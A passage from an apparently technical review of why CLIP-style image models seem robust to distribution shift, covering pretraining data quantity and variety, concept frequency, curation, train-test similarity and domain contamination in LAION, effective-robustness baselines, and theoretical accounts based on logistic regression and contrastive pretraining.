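The difference probably comes from fine-tuning. A zero-shot model is trained on one dataset, and a random sample of that dataset has the same mix of content as the whole. A fine-tuned model is also trained on the wildlife pictures, which stay the same in every run, so shrinking the pretraining set reduces the share of its learning that comes from pretraining. With 5,000 pretraining images, the model learns almost everything from the wildlife pictures and lands on the line for training from scratch. In the terms of Nguyen and colleagues, shrinking the pretraining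 set changes the mixture of data as well as the amount. Ramanujan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, quantity should stop mattering once pretraining has supplied what it can. Their CLIP results are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on the wildlife pictures, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million pairs all fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

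So quantity mattered on the wildlife task, in the range from thousands of images to roughly a million. Ramanujan and colleagues found that on fMoW, a satellite-image benchmark, pretrained models and models trained from scratch fall on the same line after fine-tuning. Most of the pairs of domains they tested in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other images, showed no gap either. The exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches, where merging ImageNet's classes into 232 groups removed all the extra robustness. On the wildlife task, the same change had removed only a little.

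The variety of the fine-tuning data can matter too. *Opportunities of Self Supervised Learning for GNSS* (2026), a study of satellite positioning, reports that more varied pretraining data helped most when the test conditions differed slightly from those in training. When the difference was large, more varied fine-tuning data gave the largest gain and more varied pretraining data gave almost none.

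### Concepts and how often they appear

Other experiments also held the number of images constant and changed the number of classes, but they measured performance on a target task instead of effective robustness. *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training* (2023) reports that for robot control, pretraining on 500,000 ImageNet images from 1,000 classes gave 7% better performance than pretraining on the same number from 500 classes, though it calls this result not fully definitive. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) varied the number of classes in a set of 100,000 ImageNet images and found that moderate variety helped. Too much variety may make contrastive training too easy, since telling a dog from a lorry requires less detailed features than telling two dogs apart. On a dataset of species photographs, more variety lowered performance. These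 results don't contradict Ramanujan and colleagues, because a change can raise accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests and leave the model on the same trend line.

The number of classes also doesn't show how often each one appears. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appear in five pretraining sets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if a search of the caption and an image-tagging model both found the concept. They compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of ten CLIP models on each concept.

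Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count,

$$\mathrm{acc}\approx a+b\log_{10} f,$$

where $f$ is the number of matching pairs and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in a concept's pictures therefore brings the same gain, $b$. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures adds ten points, the next ten points take another 90,000 pictures. The relation held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets from a set of 200 million, and also for models trained only on generated images and captions.

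This is a comparison between concepts, so it cannot show the effect of adding pictures of one rare concept. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. Over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the pretraining sets, and the same concepts tended to be rare in all of them. Concept counts had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between datasets, despite large differences in size and collection method. A bigger web crawl therefore adds pictures of everything in roughly the same proportions, and does not necessarily cover concepts more evenly.

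The researchers built a test of 130,000 pictures covering 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap was smaller for larger models. So CLIP still does worse on rare concepts, even though it depends less on class counts than ordinary classifiers do.

### Closeness to the target task

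*On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning* (Hammoud, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses "diversity" to mean the number of unique images a model sees under a fixed budget, which Ramanujan and colleagues would call quantity. Training on a bigger dataset usually takes more computation, so Hammoud and colleagues fixed the total number of images processed, $C=N\times E$, where $N$ is the number of unique images and $E$ is the number of passes through them. With $C$ at 50 million, a model could see 5,000 images 10,000 times each or 50,000 images 1,000 times each.

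When the pretraining images came from the same dataset as the target task, more unique images improved results for all seven image-only methods tested. With SimCLR, a linear probe on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) scored 38.0% after pretraining on 5,000 images and 58.6% after 50,000. When the pretraining images came from elsewhere, large and varied collections, including web images and generated ones, did not outperform smaller collections closer to the task. These scores measure the accuracy of the features on the target task, so they are not direct evidence about effective robustness, for which Ramanujan and colleagues found that closeness to the task hardly mattered.

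In *On the Importance of Pretraining Data Alignment for Atomic Property Prediction*, Ghunaim, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) found a similar result for models pretrained to predict energies and forces in molecules and materials. They measured how close each of four pretraining datasets was to each target task by comparing the means and covariances of a network's features on the two. Pretraining on the closest dataset matched or beat an existing model pretrained on all four, with a training budget of 10 million examples instead of 240 million. The large mixture included the closest dataset, so the other data diluted it, and adding poorly matched data sometimes made predictions worse. The main tests were in-distribution. ANI-1x, the dataset closest to most of the tasks, was also designed for the greatest chemical variety, so a dataset can be both varied and close to the task.

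Recent robotics results are mixed. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), pretraining on human demonstrations of 300 tasks prepared robots for new tasks better than demonstrations of 50 did, especially when data for the new tasks was limited. But adding machine-generated demonstrations made the results worse. *MESA* (2026) reports that adding ten demonstrations from each of 736 extra tasks, with computation fixed, gave no consistent gain. The extra tasks reused the same verbs with different objects, so they may have added little of the variety the tests required. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls the advantage of variety over volume the most consistent finding in robot learning, but adds that the field still needs experiments that vary the two independently.

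### Choosing what to train on

If a poor source dilutes a good one, removing poor data should help. Nguyen and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting. If the model used to filter a dataset is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data, training on the filtered data produces a more robust model, though never one more robust than the filtering model. This offers an explanation for LAION, whose creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard web images and captions with a similarity below 0.3. The explanation requires CLIP to be more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered web data, which was still unknown.

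Such a filter may also remove variety. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) shows that choosing generated images by CLIP score favours typical examples of a class and misses part of the real distribution. Filters can also improve ordinary accuracy more than accuracy under shift. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) lists published results on DataComp, a benchmark in which researchers choose training data from a common pool of web pairs. Between the weakest and the strongest of three filtering methods, ImageNet accuracy rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, but average accuracy on the ImageNet shifts rose only from 27.4% to 30.3%. The pools differed a little in size.

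A curated subset can beat the full dataset even when all the images show the same kind of object. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that training on 1.2 million microscope images, sampled to correct the imbalance between common and rare crystal shapes, produced a better model than training on the full three million.

The largest recent claim for data curation is in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a paper from DatologyAI, which sells curation. The team trained models that answer questions about images. Starting from a public set of about 10 million examples, they removed duplicates, filtered out poor examples, rebalanced the mixture and added synthetic data. With the same network, training recipe and amount of computation, the average score across 20 benchmarks rose by 11.7 points.

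The team also reports that its average score on nine "out-of-distribution" benchmarks rose from 52.2 to 59.4. It uses the term for benchmarks that did not inform its curation decisions, which is a looser standard than a measured difference between training and test data. All nine improved, so the gains were not confined to the benchmarks that informed curation. The other eleven, which did inform it, improved by 15.4 points, or by 4.8 without the four that ask a model to locate things in a picture. But the pipeline combined several changes, including synthetic data made for particular tasks, so the headline result does not show how much of the gain came from better variety and how much from a closer match to the benchmarks.

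Whether extra data helps can also depend on which ability is measured. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text, video, captioned images and navigation recordings. The broadest mixture gave the best answers to questions about images. But models trained on text and captioned images predicted ordinary text worse than models trained on text alone. Adding video without captions did not have this effect. Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions caused the harm because they differ from ordinary prose. They compared three sources of captions and found that the two that differed more from the main text data harmed text prediction more.

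## How much of the gain comes from training images that resemble the test images?

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are out-of-distribution tests for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs. They may not be for a model trained on web images, which include many drawings, paintings and cartoons. A CLIP model that recognises a sketched tortoise may have learned something general about tortoises, but it may also have trained on thousands of sketches, including some of tortoises and perhaps the test image itself.

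Sample contamination means that the training data contains test images or near copies of them. Domain contamination means that it contains other images of the same kind or style as the test images. Deleting a copied tortoise sketch from the training set addresses sample contamination but leaves every other sketch in place. Two overlapping teams led from Tübingen measured the effect of sample contamination in 2023 and of domain contamination in 2024, and their results look contradictory at first.

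### Near copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared the ImageNet tests with LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They passed the pictures through the image network of an existing CLIP model and used the cosine similarity $s$ of two pictures' vectors as a measure of how alike they are in content and style. For a test image $t$ and a training set $\mathcal{D}$, the nearest-neighbour similarity is that of the closest training picture:

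$$s_{\text{test}}(t,\mathcal{D})=\max_{x\in\mathcal{D}} s(t,x).$$

LAION-400M contained near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near copies of 0.04%. For ImageNet's validation photographs, the figures were 0.14% for LAION and 2.7% for ImageNet's training set. Near copies are therefore rare, but similar images are common, since for 98% of the sketches and 88% of the ImageNet-R images, the most similar picture was in LAION and not in ImageNet. LAION held the most similar picture for only 39% of the ImageNetV2 images.

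A CLIP model trained on LAION classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when its training data contained no similar image, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate. This doesn't prove that the similar images helped, because a clear, typical sketch is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar images on the web. To test for an effect, the researchers had to remove images from the training data and train again.

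LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near duplicates, trains a CLIP model almost as good as the full set does. Removing the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on that test set much more than removing the same number at random. Removing the least similar images lowered accuracy little. Udandarao and colleagues also saw accuracy fall substantially when they removed the training images most similar to their test images.

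But removing 50 million images takes out a great deal besides close relatives of the test images. The main experiment in 2023 was more selective, and its aim was to make LAION as unlike each test as ImageNet already is. The researchers call the full list of nearest-neighbour similarities, one for each test image, the similarity gap between a training set and a test set. They added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION-200M, with captions of the form "a photo of a tortoise", and then kept only the images in

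$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}}=\{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{LAION}} : s(t,x)\le s_{\text{test}}(t,\mathcal{D}_{\text{ImageNet}})\ \text{for every test image } t\}.$$

For each test image, the team removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than any ImageNet image was. For example, if the ImageNet photograph most similar to a tortoise sketch has a similarity of 0.6 to it, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is removed. The team did this for six test sets separately and for all six together, and trained a new CLIP model from scratch each time. The table gives zero-shot accuracies in percent.

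| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M with ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Pruned for all six tests | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 58.6 | 44.4 |

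Removing training images that resembled the sketches lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, and doing the same for ImageNet-R lowered its accuracy there by 3.4 points. Accuracy on the other tests hardly changed. An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would get about 14% of the sketches right. Relative to that baseline, pruning reduced CLIP's effective robustness on sketches from about 36 points to about 31. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity to the test images was not the main reason for CLIP's robustness, and credited the scale and diversity of its training data.

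The pruning equalises how similar the nearest training image is to each test image, but not how many other training images are almost as similar. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION set still had 8.9 million images within a tenth of the similarity limit, while ImageNet had 131,000. The researchers expected this large, varied group of images to strongly affect CLIP's performance. The similarity measure also comes from a CLIP model, so it could miss resemblances that CLIP's vectors represent poorly. A larger CLIP model gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six tests, but both models could miss the same resemblances.

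The same study produced a core set of 100 million LAION images by discarding those least similar to the six ImageNet tests. A CLIP model trained on it averaged 50.7% accuracy across these tests, against 51.1% for one trained on the full 400 million and 43.7% for one trained on 100 million images chosen only by removing near duplicates. Because the selection used the test images themselves, the core set is a research tool. In several cases, discarding images unlike ImageNet lowered accuracy on two tests of handwritten digits and house numbers, so the discarded images were useful for other tasks even though they contributed little to the ImageNet tests.

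### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that their pruning left many sketches in the training set. Removing every sketch would require a classifier that could recognise one, and it was unclear whether to count cases such as a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) classifies images as natural, renditions or ambiguous based on their texture. Images that keep fine-grained texture count as natural, including photographs and high-quality computer renderings. Images with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. Images with elements of both, such as a pencil drawing with the artist's hand in view, are ambiguous, as are images that consist mainly of text. One annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images this way, and two others relabelled 3,000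 of them. The majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

The team used these labels to train several classifiers on top of an existing CLIP model, and picked one for natural images and one for renditions. They set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted from a validation set belonged to the class. At these thresholds, the classifiers also rejected well over half of the images that did belong. Applying them to LAION-200M produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions.

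They also cleaned the test sets, which mixed renditions with natural images. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. A similar sample from DomainNet's photograph collection contained 111 renditions. Cleaning cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of equal size, about 57 million images each. The sets were LAION-Natural, two versions of it in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million natural images, and a random sample of LAION-200M. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on the cleaned tests, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

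| Training set | Natural tests (%) | Rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Swapping 16 million renditions into the training set more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 21.98% on renditions in the uncleaned tests, but stray photographs in those tests inflated that score.

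The random sample did nearly as well as the sets with many more renditions. The team estimates that 7.9% to 13.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, or roughly 4.5 to 8 million images in a sample of this size. A few million renditions were evidently enough for most of the gain. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, but these can't have been essential, because the mixtures of natural images and renditions matched its performance without them.

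More data did not close the gap. The researchers trained pairs of models on 4 to 57 million images, one on only natural images and the other on the same number of random LAION images. At every dataset size, the natural-image model reached only about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests, but matched or beat it on natural images.

### Why both results hold

Results from the 2024 classifiers also explain why pruning caused only small losses in 2023. When the team ran the classifiers on the set pruned for all six tests, at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions. That is more than 11 million images, or about three-quarters of the clear renditions that LAION-200M had before pruning. The pruned set therefore contained more renditions than the random sample that reached 39.58%. By the same strict count, 0.4% of ImageNet's training images are renditions.

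The pruned set had few images that closely resembled the test sketches but millions of other drawings, and a CLIP model trained on it still did well. The model trained on LAION-Natural, which had almost no drawings, did badly. CLIP's performance therefore depended mostly on having drawings of any kind in the training data, and near copies of the test drawings added only a little. The pruning experiment still shows that CLIP can generalize from some drawings to quite different ones, but this is a weaker ability than recognising drawings after training only on photographs.

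The 2024 paper concludes that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". This fits the rendition tests fairly well, but not the other ImageNet shifts. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist mostly of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION images, so drawings in the training data don't explain CLIP's advantage on those tests. Some subtler overlap might, such as web photographs taken from odd angles, but nobody has yet defined such a domain clearly enough to remove it. Sample contamination doesn't explain the advantage on ObjectNet, at least, because the 2023 search found no near copies of its images in either LAION or ImageNet.

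### From sketches of cats to sketches of dogs

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of familiar parts, such as recognising a sketch of a dog after training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. It may explain the 2023 result, but that experiment could not test it properly because the pruning removed pictures one at a time by similarity, which doesn't guarantee that it removed every sketch of a dog.

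In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), a separate group at Freiburg, directly controlled the combinations of style and class in the training data. They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs plus chosen styles and classes from DomainNet, which contains photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They kept the training sets comparable in size and always tested on the same classes in the held-out style. The table gives the results for sketches.

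| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| The other four styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The other four styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The other four styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| The other four styles, and sketches including the test classes | 44.3 |

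Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles, but no sketches, raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points. This closed about two-fifths of the gap to the model trained on sketches of the test classes. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures also improved, but remained less accurate than the CLIP models.

Adding sketches of some DomainNet classes to the training data did not improve accuracy, which is odd, since the model had now been trained on that style. Kempf and colleagues suspected that a model trained on sketches of only some classes may learn to assign every sketch to one of them, which would hurt it in the zero-shot test, where it must choose among all the DomainNet classes. When they replaced the sketches with ones of objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

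This kind of generalization failed for doodles. After training on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes, CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from those classes and 1.7% from the rest. Removing mentions of style from the captions did not help. The researchers found that the network processed doodles with fewer of the intermediate features it used for other styles. Their explanation is that the model had learned a separate way of recognising doodles that did not work for objects it had seen only in other styles.

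Kempf and colleagues interpret the 2023 pruning result as compositional generalization, because the pruned LAION set contained many styles and sketches of things outside the test classes, much like their best condition without sketches of the test classes. They say further analysis is needed to rule out other factors. Their training sets had about 0.5 million to 10 million images, far fewer than LAION, and the added DomainNet images had template captions. The pattern was the same for three different base sets within that range.

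How often objects appear together also matters. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used generated pictures, each showing an ImageNet object along with something else, to test a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The model's accuracy depended on how much more often the concepts occurred together in the training data than chance would predict, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18 points. Larger models did only slightly better on unusual combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) used real pictures of objects that had never appeared together in the training data, and found that CLIP's success depended on how common each object was on its own. Familiar parts therefore help with new combinations, but they help less when the combination is more unusual.

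### Changing the baseline instead of the data

Another approach is to keep the training data the same and change how effective robustness is calculated. The usual calculation uses ImageNet as the in-distribution test for every model. Shi and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by comparing models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on Flickr pictures from YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the in-distribution test set was held out from YFCC. In each case, the models that had not trained on the in-distribution source scored lower on that test, so their accuracy under shift looked surprisingly high.

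Their remedy is to use both in-distribution tests at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on pictures held out from the other training set, the expected accuracy under shift, $\beta(x,y)$, satisfies

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y))=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b.$$

This is a plane instead of the line described earlier, with $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ fitted to many models. The web datasets have no class labels, so the researchers made test sets for them by matching captions to ImageNet class names. The next table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION images.

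| Shifted test | Against ImageNet only | Against ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers after accounting for each model's training data.

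The LAION models recognise more drawings than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, and the new calculation changes only the predicted accuracy on drawings. A test set held out from LAION probably contains drawings too, so a model's score on it partly measures its skill with drawings, and the prediction now takes that skill into account. This agrees with the finding on domain contamination. It also agrees with Fang and colleagues that the training data determine the gains, though they called the gains robustness and Shi and colleagues do not.

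The averages near zero are a little less impressive than they look, because the 14 LAION models were among those used to fit the plane, which pulls their average towards it. Shi and colleagues therefore also tested public CLIP models not used in the fitting. The average for those trained on LAION fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, which supports the main result. But 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R, offset in the average by small negative values on sketches and ObjectNet, so the plane does not predict every test well. The calculation also needs a test set drawn from each model's training data, so it can't cover OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training images are private.

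### How far the evidence reaches

The LAION-Natural experiment is the most direct evidence on domain contamination, but it covers only one pair of domains. All the models used the same fairly small image network, and none trained on more than 57 million images. The 2024 team expects the result to hold at larger scales because the gap stayed constant from 4 to 57 million images. That is reasonable, but it is untested at the hundreds of millions of images used to train the best CLIP models.

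The definition of a rendition also matters. A classifier that goes by texture will count a very realistic painting as natural and a photograph edited to look cartoonish as a rendition, while a definition based on how someone made the picture would do the opposite. The strict thresholds also favour the clearest examples of each class. The team did not match the objects in LAION-Natural with those in LAION-Rendition, so swapping one for the other changes the subjects of the training images as well as their style. The swap barely changed accuracy on natural images, so the difference in subjects is unlikely to explain all of the 24-point gain, but it may explain some of it.

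Some of the remaining 17.81% may come from stray drawings. On held-out LAION images, the annotator labeled about 95% of the pictures that the classifier accepted as natural. At that rate, LAION-Natural could contain close to three million ambiguous pictures and renditions. Even so, photographs appear to help with drawings. Random guessing would score 0.5% or less on these tests, which have between 200 and 1,000 classes. When renditions were added step by step to fixed sets of natural images, models with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Natural images seem to teach features that models can apply to drawings after training on a modest number of them. Still, a small number of renditions improved accuracy on drawings more than a far larger number of photographs did.

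Later work mostly supports the warning about contamination. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the accuracy of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet fell on datasets further from ImageNet, and describes this as consistent with the 2024 result. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues built a test from image distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data, because scores on older tests no longer showed whether models generalized or had seen the distortions in training.

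The same problem arises outside image recognition. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) tests pretrained time-series forecasting models on data recorded after their training ended, which rules out sample contamination. The models were strong in some subject areas and unnecessary in others, and neither the regularity nor the predictability of a series explained the differences. The largest advantage was in the subject area that made up most of one model's pretraining data, and only that model's family had this advantage. The researchers argue that a benchmark must hold out whole subject areas as well as dates to measure generalization, which is possible only if developers disclose what their models were trained on.

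## Why would pretraining on varied data help in theory?

Experiments show that varied pretraining data can make a model more robust, but not why. Theorists have proposed three mechanisms. Pretraining may set weights that fine-tuning does not change. It may teach the model to represent images so that the difference between two classes is similar in photographs and sketches. And with enough variety, a general rule may become easier to learn than a shortcut. The proofs are for models far simpler than CLIP.

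### Weights that fine-tuning leaves alone

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, analysed logistic regression. Each input is a vector $x$ with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Fine-tuning minimizes

$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\ln\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\right)$$

by gradient descent, starting from weights $w_{\text{init}}$ that are either random or the result of pretraining. The gradient is

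$$\nabla L(w)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\frac{y}{1+e^{y\,w\cdot x}}\,x .$$

Every term in this sum is a multiple of a fine-tuning input, so gradient descent can only move the weights along directions that those inputs span. Call the space of these directions $W$. The part of $w_{\text{init}}$ perpendicular to $W$ never changes. Inside $W$ the loss has a single minimum, $w^*$, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. (The proof assumes that a minimum exists, which excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.) The final weights are therefore

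$$\hat w = w^* + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\,w_{\text{init}} .$$

For any input in $W$, the perpendicular part contributes nothing to the score, so the fine-tuning data alone determine the prediction. Pretraining affects predictions only for inputs that vary in some direction the fine-tuning data lack.

Suppose a classifier has to tell tortoises ($y=+1$) from sea turtles ($y=-1$) using two features. The first is shell shape ($+1$ for domed, $-1$ for flat), which matches the label in 80% of photographs. There are two cases to compare for the second feature.

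- Lighting is 0 by day and 1 at night, and every fine-tuning photograph shows daylight. Training sets the shell weight to $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ and never touches the lighting weight, because the gradient in that direction is always zero.
- Background is $+1$ for land and $-1$ for water, and it matches the label in 90% of the fine-tuning photographs, independently of the shell. Training sets the shell weight to 1.39 and the background weight to $\ln 9\approx 2.20$, whatever their initial values.

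A pretrained model starts with a weight of 0 on the second feature because its pretraining images showed animals in all conditions, while a randomly initialized model might start at $-2$.

| Second feature | Final weights, pretrained | Final weights, random start | Shifted test | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | (1.39, 0) | (1.39, −2) | All photographs at night | 80% | 50% |
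| Background | (1.39, 2.20) | (1.39, 2.20) | Background unrelated to label | 50% | 50% |

At night, the random initialization subtracts 2 from every score, so the model calls every animal a sea turtle. Pretraining prevents this error, but it doesn't stop the model from relying on the background, because the fine-tuning data overwrite whatever it had learned about water and land. With or without pretraining, the model then follows the background even when the shell contradicts it.

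Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift out-of-support if the test contains inputs that the fine-tuning distribution could not reasonably produce, such as night photographs after training on daylight. In an in-support shift, the test contains the same kinds of inputs in different proportions, as when tortoises appear on beaches more often. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with out-of-support shifts but not with biases in the fine-tuning data. Their tests on 55 pretrained ImageNet models, the largest with a billion parameters, were consistent with this rule.

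The theorem shows where pretraining can make a difference, but the difference could be harmful. A model whose pretraining images showed only sea turtles at night would start with a negative lighting weight and keep it. A pretraining set that varies in many ways can help by putting more of these weights at sensible values. This would fit the finding by Ramanujan and colleagues that pictures of objects prepared a model for wildlife as well as pictures of animals did, since lighting and viewpoint vary in both kinds of picture.

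The argument has limits even as a model of fine-tuning. It assumes that training runs until the loss stops falling. A model that stops earlier also keeps some of its initial weights inside $W$. The argument also depends on how the inputs are coded. If daylight were 1 and night 0, the lighting weight would add a constant to every fine-tuning score, and training would change that weight. In a deep network, the inputs to the last layer are learned features, which end-to-end fine-tuning changes and can distort.

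### How contrastive pretraining connects photographs and sketches

The logistic-regression argument takes the features as given. Other researchers have studied why pretrained features transfer between domains, starting from unsupervised domain adaptation. In this setting, a developer has labelled images from one domain, such as sketches, and unlabelled images from another, such as photographs, and wants to classify the photographs.

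The usual way to adapt a classifier from a labelled domain to an unlabelled one is to train features that look the same in both, so that a classifier can't tell which domain an image came from. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method, running contrastive pretraining without labels on images from both domains and then fine-tuning on the labelled ones. Across 12 pairs of domains from DomainNet, this averaged 44.9% accuracy on the unlabelled domain, against 45.8% for the best competing method, which trained for matching features. Yet the contrastive features did not match across domains. A classifier could predict an image's domain from them with 8% error, compared with 14% for the competing method's features.

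Shen and colleagues base their explanation on the distortions that contrastive training applies to its two copies of each image. Some distortions are severe, such as cropping to 8% of the image or removing the colours, and a small grey crop from a photograph of a clock can look much like a crop from a sketch of one. Distortions therefore link images that started out different. Shen and colleagues measure the link between two images by the probability that distorting a single original twice produces those two images.

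Consider four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Let $\rho$ be the strength of an image's link to itself, $\alpha$ the link between images of the same class in different domains, $\beta$ the link between different classes in the same domain, and $\gamma$ the link when both differ. The links form a matrix $A$ with one row and one column for each image:

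| | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | $\rho$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ |
| Butterfly sketch | $\beta$ | $\rho$ | $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ |
| Clock photo | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\rho$ | $\beta$ |
| Butterfly photo | $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\rho$ |

Shen and colleagues use a version of the contrastive loss whose best solution is known exactly. A network with $k$ features learns the $k$ eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. $A$ has four eigenvectors, so a network with three features must drop one. The next table lists all four, with their eigenvalues for two illustrative sets of link strengths. Both sets use $\rho=10$, with $\alpha=3$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ in set 1 and $\alpha=1$, $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=2$ in set 2.

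| Values for the four images, in order | What it separates | Eigenvalue | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 16 | 16 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Sketches from photos | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 8 | 10 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Clocks from butterflies | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 10 | 6 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | Clock sketch and butterfly photo from the other two | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 6 | 8 |

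In set 1, a distortion is less likely to change both class and domain than to change only one, so the network drops the last eigenvector and keeps one feature for domain and another for class. The domain feature is constant across the two sketches, so a classifier trained on them uses the class feature, which also classifies the photos correctly. The sketches and photos can be far apart in the feature space, as long as the direction from clocks to butterflies is the same in both.

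In set 2, a clock photo has a stronger link to a butterfly sketch than to a clock sketch. The network drops the class feature and keeps the mixed one. The mixed feature still separates the two sketches, so the classifier makes no training errors, but it gets both photos wrong.

The main theorem extends the example to $r$ classes with $n$ images for each combination of class and domain, where links form at random with probabilities $\rho$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If $\rho$ exceeds $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and both exceed $\gamma$, then a linear classifier is trained on one domain and its error on the other shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The error shrinks faster when the gap between $\gamma$ and the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is wide.

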